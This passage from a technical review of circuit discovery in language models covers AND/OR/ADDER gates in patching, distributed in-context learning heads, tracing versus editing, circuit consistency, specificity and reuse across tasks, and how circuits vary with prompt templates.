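| A₁ only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A₂ only | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Corrupting one activation in a clean run means starting from the top row and switching off one head. The AND output falls from 1 to 0 and the ADDER output falls to 1 or 1.5, so both heads look important in these two cases. The OR output stays at 1 whichever head is switched off, so the test misses both OR edges.

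Restoring one activation in a corrupted run means starting from the bottom row, where both heads are off, and switching on one head. Either head alone raises the OR output from 0 to 1 and also raises the ADDER output. The AND output stays at 0 because the other head is still off, so this test misses both AND edges.

Most search methods replace clean activations with corrupted ones, and their results depend on whether they make removals permanent. ACDC does, and it finds one edge of an OR gate, as in Conmy and colleagues' toy network. EAP finds neither edge because it scores each one with all the others intact. Chen and colleagues did not test EAP-IG, which averages over blends of the clean and corrupted prompts. This should help in principle, since both heads are weak on blends close to the corrupted prompt, and the OR output then depends on each of them.

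The gates also explain why an incomplete circuit can pass one test and fail another. To pass when run alone, a circuit needs every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate. To pass the removal test, it needs every OR and ADDER edge but only one edge from each AND gate, because losing one input disables the gate. A circuit missing half of an AND gate's edges can therefore pass the removal test, while one missing half of an OR gate's edges can fail it even though every edge it includes is real.

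Chen and colleagues address this by intervening in both directions and adding the effects. In ACDC, for example, they keep an edge if the effect of corrupting it in a clean run plus the effect of restoring it in a corrupted run exceeds the threshold. To identify the gates, they compare a circuit found by corrupting with one of equal size found by restoring. They label edges that appear only in the corrupting circuit AND, edges that appear only in the restoring circuit OR, and edges that appear in both ADDER. They checked these labels on IOI by removing one or two edges that feed the same node. For AND gates, removing two edges did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one did little damage, and for ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one.

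Chen and colleagues tested the combined method on IOI and two other tasks, using it with ACDC, EAP and EdgePruning, which learns a mask over edges. They compared combined and standard circuits of the same size, from 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing a combined circuit hurt performance noticeably more than removing a standard one, especially with EAP. The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, two runs differed on average by about 22 fewer edges with ACDC and about 90 fewer with EdgePruning. Faithfulness improved clearly only for EAP, and they acknowledge that this makes it hard to demonstrate an advantage over existing circuits.

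In the IOI circuit, OR gates mostly join heads with the same function, while AND gates join heads with different functions. For example, the heads that continue a repeated pattern need input both from heads that detect a repeated token and from heads that look at the previous token. This supports the classification, because it is what we would expect of redundancy and cooperation. But real components can fall between the categories. If other components make up for 70% of the effect of losing a head, that head behaves partly like an OR input and partly like an ADDER input, and its label will depend on the threshold. Both tests would miss a purely dormant backup, because corrupting it in a clean run changes nothing and its clean activation contains no answer to restore.

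### A mechanism spread over many heads

Removing single components is also uninformative when many of them each contribute a little. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how a language model learns arbitrary labels from its prompt. The prompt lists up to a dozen short sentences, each followed by a made-up label. Complaints might be labeled "bar" and compliments "foo", for example. The model then labels a new sentence. Gao and Gao score it by the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. A margin of 2 nats (units of natural logarithm) means that the model gives the right label about seven times the probability of the wrong one.

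In Qwen3-4B, about twenty heads write the class of each sentence into the label that follows it. About ninety heads in later layers, the readers, then compare the new sentence's class with the stored classes and copy the matching labels. Another two dozen heads, the brakes, make the most recent label less likely.

No single reader is necessary. Removing the most important one lowered the margin by only 0.09 nats. Removing twenty readers together lowered it by 0.74, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.02. Gao and Gao chose the twenty readers on one set of prompts and tested them on another, so the difference does not come just from picking heads that happened to matter on the test prompts.

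Part of the reason is that no head directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 needs at least seven heads. Limited output is not the whole explanation, however, because amplifying a few readers did not fully compensate for removing the others. When Gao and Gao removed seventeen of the twenty readers, multiplying the output of the other three by four reduced the loss from 0.89 to 0.46 nats with the labels "zorp" and "quil", but only from 0.50 to 0.44 with "foo" and "bar". Multiplying by eight gave worse results. The seventeen readers evidently carry information that the three lack, but Gao and Gao do not establish why training spread the work in this way.

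They also tested whether the heads they identified were enough. They kept those heads and the late MLP blocks, and replaced the output of every other head at the final position, where the model gives its answer. Earlier positions ran normally, so the test covers how the model reads the stored labels but not how it stores them. The first circuit had 79 heads. A further study with meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food", added 110, for a final set of 189.

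| Heads kept | Change in margin, "foo"/"bar" | Change in margin, "zorp"/"quil" |
|---|---|---|
| First circuit (79 heads) | −0.28 | −0.47 |
| Random set of about 79 | −0.65 | −0.98 |
| Final circuit (189 heads) | +0.89 | +1.26 |
| Random set of 189 | −0.64 | −0.98 |
| None | −0.69 | −0.95 |

The full model's margins were 0.55 and 1.14. Random sets of 189 heads did no better than keeping no heads, so the final circuit's result does not come from its size. In the instruction-tuned version, removing the same 189 heads did as much damage as removing every head, so the group is necessary even though the individual heads are not.

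The final circuit is still a poor copy of the model. It more than doubles both margins, because the late heads it leaves out also reduce them on balance. Wang and colleagues' faithfulness score counts a gap in either direction, so the 79-head circuit is the better match by that measure. The replacement value also matters. When Gao and Gao used averages over natural text, an earlier 67-head version did no better than random heads.

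Gao and Gao accept that their account fails minimality, but argue that such populations are circuits in the ordinary sense. Each population reads and writes definite signals, which matter far more than random directions of the same kind. The failure is also less clear-cut because they tested single heads only in the intact network, and many reader heads might still pass Wang and colleagues' weaker criterion.

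The 189 heads are 16% of the model's 1,152, a similar share to the IOI circuit's 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads (18%). A circuit that may grow until it passes could still explain very little, but the comparison with random sets makes the claim of localisability testable. That claim would be seriously undermined if random groups of the same size did equally well, or if the group had to include most of the network. The evidence therefore counts against requiring every head to be necessary, but not against requiring the behaviour to depend on an identifiable part of the network. For a mechanism like this one, it makes more sense to apply the removal test to whole groups.

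### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Researchers often try to confirm that a component stores a fact by editing the component, which should change the fact. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used this reasoning to design ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by altering one weight matrix in one MLP block. They chose the layer with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. It adds random noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "Paris" in "Paris is located in", so that the model no longer predicts the answer. It then restores clean activations a few layers at a time and measures how much of the answer's probability returns.

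In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing effects match editing success for individual facts. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at various layers, then used the editing method ROME to insert a false answer at those layers. They scored each edit by the fraction of the possible increase in the false answer's probability that it achieved.

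At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These figures need some care because ROME's scores left little variation for tracing to predict. They averaged 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. But the result also held for other measures of success, a second model, a second dataset and editing methods whose success varied more. Hase and colleagues then tried to match editing more closely to tracing by erasing facts, strengthening them, or forcing the right answer from the same noisy input that tracing uses. Even in the best case, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variance in editing success than the choice of layer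 did.

On one view, tracing shows where a model carries a fact in a normal run, while editing shows where a change can control the output. These places may differ because a transformer builds up information over many layers, so an edit at one layer may override what the model stores at another. A circuit that passes a removal test need not be the best place to edit, and a successful edit elsewhere does not refute the circuit or show that tracing is wrong.

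Later results are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines two models that generate text by filling in masked words. Across layers, tracing results and editing success correlated at 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. The higher correlation is compatible with the findings of Hase and colleagues, who compared individual facts within a layer. Tracing results and editing success can correlate strongly across layers on average even if tracing does not identify the best layer for a particular fact.

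*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support for using tracing. In Gemma3, editing the layers that tracing selected was slightly more reliable than editing the last three (95.2% against 94.8%) and scored higher on one test of generalisation (75.0 against 70.9). However, the last three layers are a weak baseline, and editing the traced layers scored worse on one measure of side effects.

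Tracing can also locate the same fact in different layers when the prompt changes. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), it placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the prompt introduced the tower. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) cites Hase and colleagues' result as a reason to doubt that tracing before editing is worth the effort.

Changing a model's behavior by editing certain components is also unreliable evidence that the behavior is located in them. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this inference in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, using truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. They used an established method that selects the 16 heads whose activations best distinguish true from false answers, then shifts those activations to make the model more truthful. With this method, editing the selected heads worked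 clearly better than editing random ones, which looked like good evidence that truthfulness was located there.

Wang and Veitch then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. Editing the chosen heads now worked about as well as an edit trained across all the heads, but so did editing 16 random heads. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five of these were just as effective, although none was good at distinguishing true answers from false ones. The chosen heads' original advantage had come from a weak editing method that happened to suit them. An edit can therefore succeed at a component that has no special role in the behaviour, so experiments need to test the same optimised edit at random components as a control.

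## Whether the same parts recur across examples and serve only that task

A removal test averages over many prompts. A circuit can score well on it by containing parts that matter on only some of the prompts, or parts that the model needs for any text. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) proposes two further criteria to catch these cases. A circuit is consistent if the same parts appear in the circuits found for individual examples of the task. It is specific if removing it harms performance on its own task more than removing another task's circuit does.

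A circuit can easily meet one of these criteria, recurrence or specificity, without meeting the other. Hanna and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, the edge from the input to the first MLP block is often crucial. A circuit made of such edges would recur on every prompt but reveal nothing about any one task. A separate list of neurons for each prompt could be very specific, but it would not describe a task either.

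### One circuit per example

Most searches average their scores over a dataset and return a single circuit. Li and Subramani ran the search separately on 1,000 examples of each task and kept the highest-scoring 10% of parts each time. They then built a consensus circuit, S_P, from the parts that appear in at least P% of the 1,000 circuits. If Cᵢ is the circuit for example i, then

Reuse@P = average over all examples of |S_P ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

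This is the share of a typical example's circuit that the consensus circuit covers. Here is a made-up task with four examples and four parts in each circuit:

| Example | Circuit | Covered at P = 50% | Covered at P = 75% | Covered at P = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 2 | A, B, C, E | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 3 | A, B, F, G | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
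| 4 | A, H, I, J | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| **Reuse@P** | | **56%** | **44%** | **25%** |

Part A appears in all four circuits, B in three and C in two, so the consensus circuit contains A, B and C at a 50% threshold, A and B at 75%, and only A at 100%.

If a search picked 10% of the parts at random each time, every part would appear in about 100 of the 1,000 circuits, so the consensus circuit at a 50% threshold would be empty and reuse would be zero. High reuse therefore rules out purely random selection, but not a search method that tends to pick the same parts whatever the prompt.

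To measure necessity, Li and Subramani set every part of the consensus circuit to zero and test the model on 200 new examples. They compare the result with the removal of a random set from outside the circuit, matched in size and in the mix of heads and MLP blocks:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the full model

If the three accuracies are 90%, 40% and 100%, necessity is 0.5. For specificity, they remove each task's circuit in turn and measure the drop in accuracy on task A:

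specificity gap = drop from removing A's circuit − average drop from removing the other tasks' circuits

If removing A's own circuit costs 60 points and removing the others costs 59 on average, the gap is 1 point.

The six tasks are two-digit addition, evaluating expressions such as "true and (false or true)", IOI, a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects in a passage, and the easy and hard sections of ARC, a set of school science questions. The five models have 2 to 4 billion parameters and belong to the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Li and Subramani searched for circuits with EAP-IG and with relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient with a signal that conserves the total importance from one layer to the next. They did everything twice, first with heads and whole MLP blocks as the parts (234 to 1,188 per model), then with single MLP neurons (229,376 to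 350,208 per model).

### Coarse parts recur, fine parts are specific

These are the results when each example's circuit holds 10% of the parts and P is 50%:

| Parts and search method | Median Reuse@P | Average necessity | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
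| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

The same heads and MLP blocks recur across a task's examples, but removing a task's own circuit damages performance on that task only slightly more than removing another task's circuit. Neurons recur less, but removing a task's own neurons does much more damage than removing another task's. This contrast also holds when activations are replaced with averages instead of zeros, where the differences in damage are 1.6 and 6.9 points for heads and MLP blocks and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons.

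RelP's 5.4-point gap comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, which have gaps of 13.1 and 13.7. The gaps for the other three models are between −1.0 and 1.1. RelP's component circuits also did little more damage than random sets, so there was little damage that could be specific to the task.

The 0.7-point gap for EAP-IG needs a different caution, because MLP blocks make up 93.5% and 98.5% of its circuits in the two Gemma models. Each model has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, so a circuit with 10% of these parts has 24. Two circuits of 24 MLP blocks must share at least 22, however different their tasks. Removing nearly every MLP block probably ruins most tasks, which would also push the gap towards zero. A random control can't match the circuit's mix of heads and MLP blocks, because only a few MLP blocks are left outside it. The Llama and Qwen circuits contain more heads, but in Llama-3.2-3B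 an example's circuit still includes on average 17 to 28 of the 28 MLP blocks, depending on the task. Smaller circuits might be more specific. When Li and Subramani kept only 1% of the parts, the addition circuit was specific in most models, though at 5% and above most component circuits were not.

Neurons are weakest on consistency. A threshold of 50% is lenient, and raising it to 75% reduces reuse to below 2%. The consensus circuit matters for most tasks, but it covers about 4% of what the search selects on a typical prompt.

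Such a consensus can leave out the components that do the task. On IOI, removing the consensus neuron circuit did not change the models' accuracy. Li and Subramani investigated this in Gemma-2-2B using features from sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few active features. Removing the 256 features that recurred across IOI examples left accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's own top features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. They conclude that the recurring features encode the template the prompts share, and that the features that select the name differ between examples.

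The trade-off also held for features on the other tasks. In Gemma-2-2B, average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, and most of the difference came from addition. The specificity gaps were nearly equal, at 28.3% and 29.7% of baseline accuracy. The feature circuits were about a tenth the size of the neuron circuits, which makes them easier to study. They were also more consistent than the neuron circuits on five of the six tasks, but far less consistent than circuits of heads and MLP blocks.

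High reuse does not show that a model has learned the task. Li and Subramani tracked OLMo-2-1B during training and found the highest reuse of heads and MLP blocks in the first 32 billion of about 4 trillion tokens, when accuracy on addition and the multiple-choice tasks was still near chance. If the model cannot do a task, a consistent circuit for it presumably reflects how the model handles the prompt or how the search ranks parts.

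### Overlap depends on the search as well as the task

The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP find for the same task and model overlap little. Their component circuits have an average Jaccard index of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks. EAP-IG's circuit for addition, for example, tends to look more like its circuit for science questions than like RelP's circuit for addition.

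Both figures are above chance, since two random sets of 10% of the parts would have an index of about 0.05. But much of the 0.56 must come from what EAP-IG tends to select, which includes many MLP blocks and more parts from early layers than RelP selects. An overlap of 0.56 between two tasks is therefore poor evidence that they share a mechanism. A researcher would first need to know how far the same method's circuits overlap for tasks that have nothing to do with each other. (How far the result of a search depends on its settings is a wider problem, which a later section takes up.)

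Overlap between circuits also depends on whether nodes or edges are counted, since two tasks can use the same heads but connect them differently. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for several tasks in GPT-2 small and found a Jaccard index of at least 0.25 for every pair when they counted nodes, but often only 0.05 to 0.15 when they counted edges.

They therefore recommend a more direct test, cross-task faithfulness, which runs one task's circuit on another task's prompts. One of their tasks asks for a category ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems") and another asks for the country of a given capital. The two circuits have a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit achieved 61% of the capital circuit's score on the capital task, but the capital circuit achieved only 20% of the category circuit's score on the category task. The category circuit is much larger, so it may include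 more of what other tasks need. The circuits for two variants of the greater-than task had a similar overlap, 0.64, and each did well on the other's prompts. Moderate overlap thus did not predict whether one circuit could perform the other's task.

### The case for shared building blocks

Low specificity is a defect only if each task should have its own circuit. A model might instead use the same general operations, such as copying a word from earlier in the text, and combine them differently for each task. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) make the best-known case for this view in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They argue that if every task had its own circuit, a complete set of circuits would be no easier to understand than the whole model.

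"Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models" compares the circuits for IOI and the Colored Objects task in GPT-2 Medium. A Colored Objects prompt lists three objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one. The paper traces both circuits by patching and keeps the most important 2% of heads for each. This gives 32 heads in all, of which 25 (78%) belong to both circuits. Both circuits detect a repeated word and use the same mover heads to copy the answer. The circuits differ in the other seven heads. In IOI, three inhibition heads steer attention away from the repeated name and a fourth head lowers its logit. In Colored Objects, three other heads pass on which object the question is about.

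MLP blocks cannot explain this overlap, because Merullo and colleagues compared only heads. The model also doesn't use the same components for every task. Only three of the 18 components in its greater-than circuit also appear in the IOI circuit, and only four appear in the Colored Objects circuit. The circuit for naming a country's capital shares four of its 16 components with both the IOI and Colored Objects circuits, and all four are mover heads. That makes sense if mover heads copy information in general, since this task also requires the model to move an answer to the end of the prompt.

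GPT-2 Medium gets only 49.6% of the Colored Objects questions right, although it always names one of the three listed colours. The three inhibition heads are active on these prompts, but they spread their attention over all the colours and so don't help the model choose. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and a fourth head, which lowers logits, to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%.

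The rise in accuracy is not very surprising, because the intervention used the researchers' knowledge of which colours were wrong, and the fourth head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. Intervening on that head alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. The changes in the mover heads are better evidence. The researchers did not intervene on these heads, yet their attention to the wrong colours fell and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. This matches what the IOI circuit, which was identified on a different task, would predict about how the same heads interact.

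The result does not fully carry over to larger models. Of the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task, five are common to both tasks in GPT-2 Large and none are in GPT-2 XL. Several heads from the XL model's IOI circuit still behave as mover heads on Colored Objects, so the model may use the same method for both tasks even though the most important heads differ.

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, studied reuse among related tasks, where they could expect to find it. They trained a small transformer on ten string operations, such as copying, reversing and repeating, and found a circuit of neurons for each. The circuits for repeating a string, doubling its last symbol and swapping its ends could also copy strings well, and copying is a large part of all three operations. Two operations often give identical outputs at most positions, which inflates measures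 of how well one operation's circuit performs another, so they also tested the circuits only at positions where the outputs differ. They then used set operations to combine circuits into new subnetworks that accounted for the model's behaviour on tasks beyond those of the original circuits. This is strong evidence that a network can contain reusable parts. But the model learned only these related operations, so the result does not establish how much of the overlap in a general language model has the same cause.

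### Telling a shared mechanism from generic infrastructure

Li and Subramani object that earlier work on reuse did not distinguish a shared algorithm from parts that every task needs. Their specificity gap helps to distinguish them because the two explanations predict different values. Suppose removing task A's circuit lowers A's score by 60 points. If A shares its whole mechanism with one of the other five tasks and nothing with the rest, removing each of the other five circuits in turn lowers A's score by an average of 12 points, and the gap is 48. If all six circuits consist of parts that any task needs, each removal lowers A's score by about 60 points and the gap is near zero. Sharing between a few related tasks therefore cannot produce an average gap of 0.7 points.

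Experiments on the parts themselves suggest the same. For each pair of tasks, Li and Subramani separately removed the parts shared by both tasks and the parts exclusive to one. Removing the shared parts did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing a task's exclusive parts usually hurt the other tasks at least as much as that task. But removing the parts exclusive to addition eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% of its accuracy on the other tasks.

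In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belong to all six EAP-IG circuits: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of the heads sends about three-quarters of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, which is common in heads that contribute nothing. Another attends to the digits in addition and to the names in IOI. Its attention pattern alone cannot show whether it performs a real step that all six tasks require or just picks out prominent words in any text.

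A control task can help test whether parts serve only one task. If some parts carry out a particular step, removing them should harm tasks that need the step and spare those that don't, even when the prompts look alike. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) used closely matched tasks of this kind, but compared circuits by overlap and cross-task faithfulness instead of removing them. The models had to calculate "2 * 1 + 3", calculate the same expression written in words, or only write the expression out in words. The two calculation circuits resembled each other despite the different vocabulary, and were more alike than the circuits for calculating and writing out the same expression.

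Circuit size can distort this comparison. When circuits included 2.5% of all edges, the writing-out circuit in Llama-3.1-8B could also calculate reasonably well. Kisako and colleagues suspect it contained unnecessary edges. This kind of transfer between tasks weakened when they used the smallest circuit that was at least 85% faithful.

A shared answer format is another confound. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports that a set of heads selected on symbolic prompts also had an effect on prompts in ordinary language, but both kinds of prompt require a "yes" or "no" answer. The heads might weigh evidence in both cases or only help to produce the answer. The same doubt applies to the three multiple-choice tasks in Li and Subramani's experiment. Under RelP, the circuit for the colour questions overlaps with the two science circuits by 0.46 to 0.86, although the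 questions have little in common except their format.

Low overlap can also be misleading. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) compared five language tasks, about grammar and word meaning, with five that require reasoning, recall or keeping track of a situation. The median edge overlap was 0.15 within the language group and 0.11 between the groups, which is little evidence of a common language mechanism. Yet circuits from the language group performed each other's tasks better than they performed tasks from the other group. Kisako and colleagues suggest this can happen because a few edges may account for much of the performance on several tasks, while an overlap count weights every edge equally.

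Overlap is more informative when it predicts something the search did not measure. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) studied 13 models. For each model, they took the 1% of MLP neurons most important for sums written in digits and measured their overlap with the neurons important for the same sums written in words.

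| Format | Average overlap with the digit circuit | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English words | 0.145 | 36.4% |
| Spanish words | 0.078 | 17.9% |
| Italian words | 0.069 | 6.8% |

Random sets of this size would overlap by about 0.005. Models with a larger overlap in English were more accurate in English (correlation 0.75). When a model barely used its digit circuit on a problem, it almost always got the answer wrong. Components that help process any text should be about as active on failures as on successes, so this pattern favours a mechanism specific to arithmetic. But de Varda and colleagues caution that using the same neurons does not show that a model follows the same procedure.

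*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) tests for shared neurons by varying circuit size. It ranks neurons separately for symbolic arithmetic, code and word problems, and measures how the overlap changes as the circuits grow. The overlap peaks while the circuits are small and then falls, so the neurons that matter most are the ones the three formats share. A large pool of generic neurons would make the overlap rise steadily.

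None of these comparisons identifies the step that the shared parts perform. To identify it, a researcher has to change the supposed step on one task and predict from the other task how later parts will respond, as Merullo and colleagues did with the inhibition heads. Running the same intervention on a control task that does not need the step would then test whether the effect is specific to the mechanism.

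## Whether the circuit holds under rewording and on worst-case inputs

Researchers usually generate the prompts for a task from a few templates and judge a circuit by its average score on them. The circuit may fail on other wordings of the task. It may also fail on a small share of the original prompts without lowering the average much. A circuit is input-independent only if it carries out the task in all these cases.

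### Different templates, different circuits

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, looked for template effects in subject-verb agreement, the task of continuing "The book on the table" with a singular verb and "The books on the table" with a plural one. They drew 1,000 prompts from 15 sentence patterns, each with a singular and a plural version. For each prompt, they scored every edge of GPT-2 small with CEAP, a refinement of EAP-IG, and kept the highest-scoring edges as that prompt's circuit.

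The circuits fell into two groups according to template. Circuits in the same group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Noise in the search is unlikely to explain this, because it would not sort the circuits by template.

Circuits also varied with the template in IOI and greater-than, and in a second model, Pythia-160M, though the differences were not always as clear. The greater-than "templates" differ in the tens digit of the year, and there are no sharp divisions between the circuits for digits 1 to 9. In IOI, even circuits with 6,000 of GPT-2 small's edges missed the faithfulness target that Wu and colleagues set, so that comparison uses rather poor circuits.

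The agreement templates differ in which noun the next verb must agree with. In "The teachers the parent", it is the last word of the prompt. In "The book from the tables", it is an earlier noun, so the model has to carry that noun's number past a second noun. A model may well handle these cases differently. If a researcher pools them as one task and averages the scores, an edge that scores 1.0 on half of the prompts and 0 on the rest averages 0.5 and ranks below an edge that scores 0.6 on every prompt. The search may then drop the first edge, even though half of the prompts depend on it.

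A circuit found on one prompt can fail badly on another. Wu and colleagues took the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and ran it on "The teachers the parent". Their score was the probability of verbs in the correct grammatical number minus that of verbs in the wrong number. On the second prompt, the full model scored 0.12 and the prompt's own circuit scored 0.07, but the circuit from the first prompt scored −0.22, which means it gave the wrong verbs more probability. The second prompt's circuit mostly worked on the first prompt, scoring 0.26 against the full model's 0.35. The two circuits overlapped little, with a Jaccard index of 0.13.

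Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in endlessly many ways. For the same reason, they doubt that editing a task's circuit can reliably steer a model's behaviour on that task. They suggest using the overlap between the circuits for different templates as a rough guide to how far to trust such an edit.

A task can have endlessly many templates without having endlessly many circuits. Thirty versions of the agreement task produced only two groups in GPT-2 small, and researchers could give a complete account if new wordings kept falling into known groups. The more serious obstacle, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge, is that researchers have no principled way to tell which templates share a circuit.

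### From tasks to families of prompts

Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, found similar splits with ACC++, a method that uses neither patching nor corrupted prompts. Avoiding corrupted prompts matters because templates that call for different corruptions could produce different circuits for that reason alone. ACC++ traces a circuit from a single run of the model. For each attention head it examines, it looks for the signals that make the head attend from one token to another. A signal is a small part of what an earlier component wrote into the residual stream. ACC++ removes signals, starting with those that seem most important, until the head's attention to the token falls below a threshold, then adds the removed signals to the circuit.

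Franco and colleagues traced IOI prompts with 15 wordings and two name orders. The correct name came first in half of the prompts ("Mary and John ... John gave") and second in the rest ("John and Mary ... John gave"). They grouped the prompts by how much their circuits overlapped, counting both edges and signals.

In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by name order, and the wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller groups based on the wording. The kind of variation that matters can therefore differ between models, and a test set that varied only the wording would have missed the split in GPT-2 small.

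The two circuits in GPT-2 small share many parts, including one of the name-mover heads, but this head receives a different signal in each. When the right name comes second, four earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair. Another head writes the same mark at the end of the prompt, and the name mover attends to the name because the marks match. This can't work when the right name comes first, and the name mover then relies on more general cues about repetition and parallel structure. A language model generated the descriptions of these signals, so Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive. But the difference between the signals doesn't depend on the descriptions, and a consistency score that counts only heads would miss it.

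The same pattern appeared across languages in mGPT, a multilingual model. IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese grouped first by name order and then by language. The model reused its components across languages but often sent them language-specific signals.

*Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, the first version of this paper, proposes analyzing circuits by prompt instead of by task, and explaining families of prompts that behave alike. Franco and colleagues represent each family with the traced circuit that has the smallest average distance to the others. This avoids the problem of averaging, since the representative is a circuit traced on an actual prompt. *Query Circuits* goes further and explains one prompt at a time. On average, a circuit with 1.3% of a model's connections recovered about 60% of the model's performance on an MMLU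 question.

The two groups make much the same observation, but Wu and colleagues see a defect in the models and in the usual notion of a task, while Franco and colleagues see a reason to make narrower claims. A narrower claim is easier to satisfy but less useful for predicting behaviour on a new prompt, because someone must first assign the prompt to a family. Researchers can still test the claim by checking whether a family's circuit works on prompts from that family that weren't used to find it.

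### Does sparse training merge the circuits?

Wu and colleagues regard separate circuits for separate templates as redundant, because a person can solve subject-verb agreement with a single rule. They asked whether a different kind of training would remove the redundancy. In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues had found that training transformers to have mostly zero weights made the circuits for individual tasks smaller, possibly because a model with few nonzero weights has to use the same circuit for every template.

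Wu and colleagues tested these models on two tasks in Python code. In the first, the model closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the second, it has to put a colon and a line break after "else" but not after "elif". They kept about 5.2% of the edges for each prompt and measured the average Jaccard index between circuits for different templates.

| Model | Overlap, quotation marks | Overlap, "else" and "elif" |
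|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.369 | 0.393 |
| Sparse, 14.8 million nonzero weights | 0.306 | 0.363 |
| Sparse, 3.7 million | 0.312 | 0.392 |
| Sparse, 0.9 million | 0.342 | 0.450 |

Two random sets of this size would have an index of about 0.03, so the templates' circuits overlap considerably in every model. But sparsity did not increase the overlap. The model with 3.7 million nonzero weights is the fairest comparison with the dense model because it is closest in overall prediction error, and its overlap is no higher on either task. Models that also limited the number of nonzero activations had even lower overlap.

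Among the sparse models, overlap rose as the number of weights fell. However, the overlap between circuits for different tasks also rose, by an amount comparable to the rise on the quotation task. A shortage of weights may make unrelated computations share the same parts. Wu and colleagues do not determine how much of the rise comes from such sharing and how much from a genuine merging of methods.

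### When a change of circuit is a fact about the model

A model may also switch circuits when the structure of the problem changes, even if the wording stays the same. Alan Sun, in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, uses such switches to predict where a model will generalise badly.

Sun avoids deciding which edges belong to the circuit. A soft circuit instead gives every edge e a number:

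c(e) = average over the inputs of (loss without e − loss of the full model)

To compare two subtasks, Sun ranks the edges by these numbers in each and calculates Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose four edges score 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 on one subtask and 0.8, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 on another. Their ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 4, 2, 3, so the correlation is 0.4. Two soft circuits are α-equivalent if their correlation is at least α. A model is circuit-stable on a task if, for every division of the task into subtasks that the researcher considers, the average correlation between randomly drawn subtasks stays above a chosen level.

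This measure needs no cutoff for circuit size, but it weights rank changes among thousands of negligible edges the same as those among important ones.

The first case study is addition in Gemma-2-2B. Sun made 64 subtasks by varying the number of digits in each operand from one to eight. With α at 0.6, the soft circuits formed about five clusters:

- both numbers have the same length;
- their lengths differ by one digit;
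- the first number is longer;
- the second number is longer;
- the second number has a single digit.

The number of clusters depends heavily on α. There is only one cluster at α = 0.4, and 80% of the clusters appear between 0.58 and 0.79. But another method of mapping the circuits, which does not use α, also separated the five groups.

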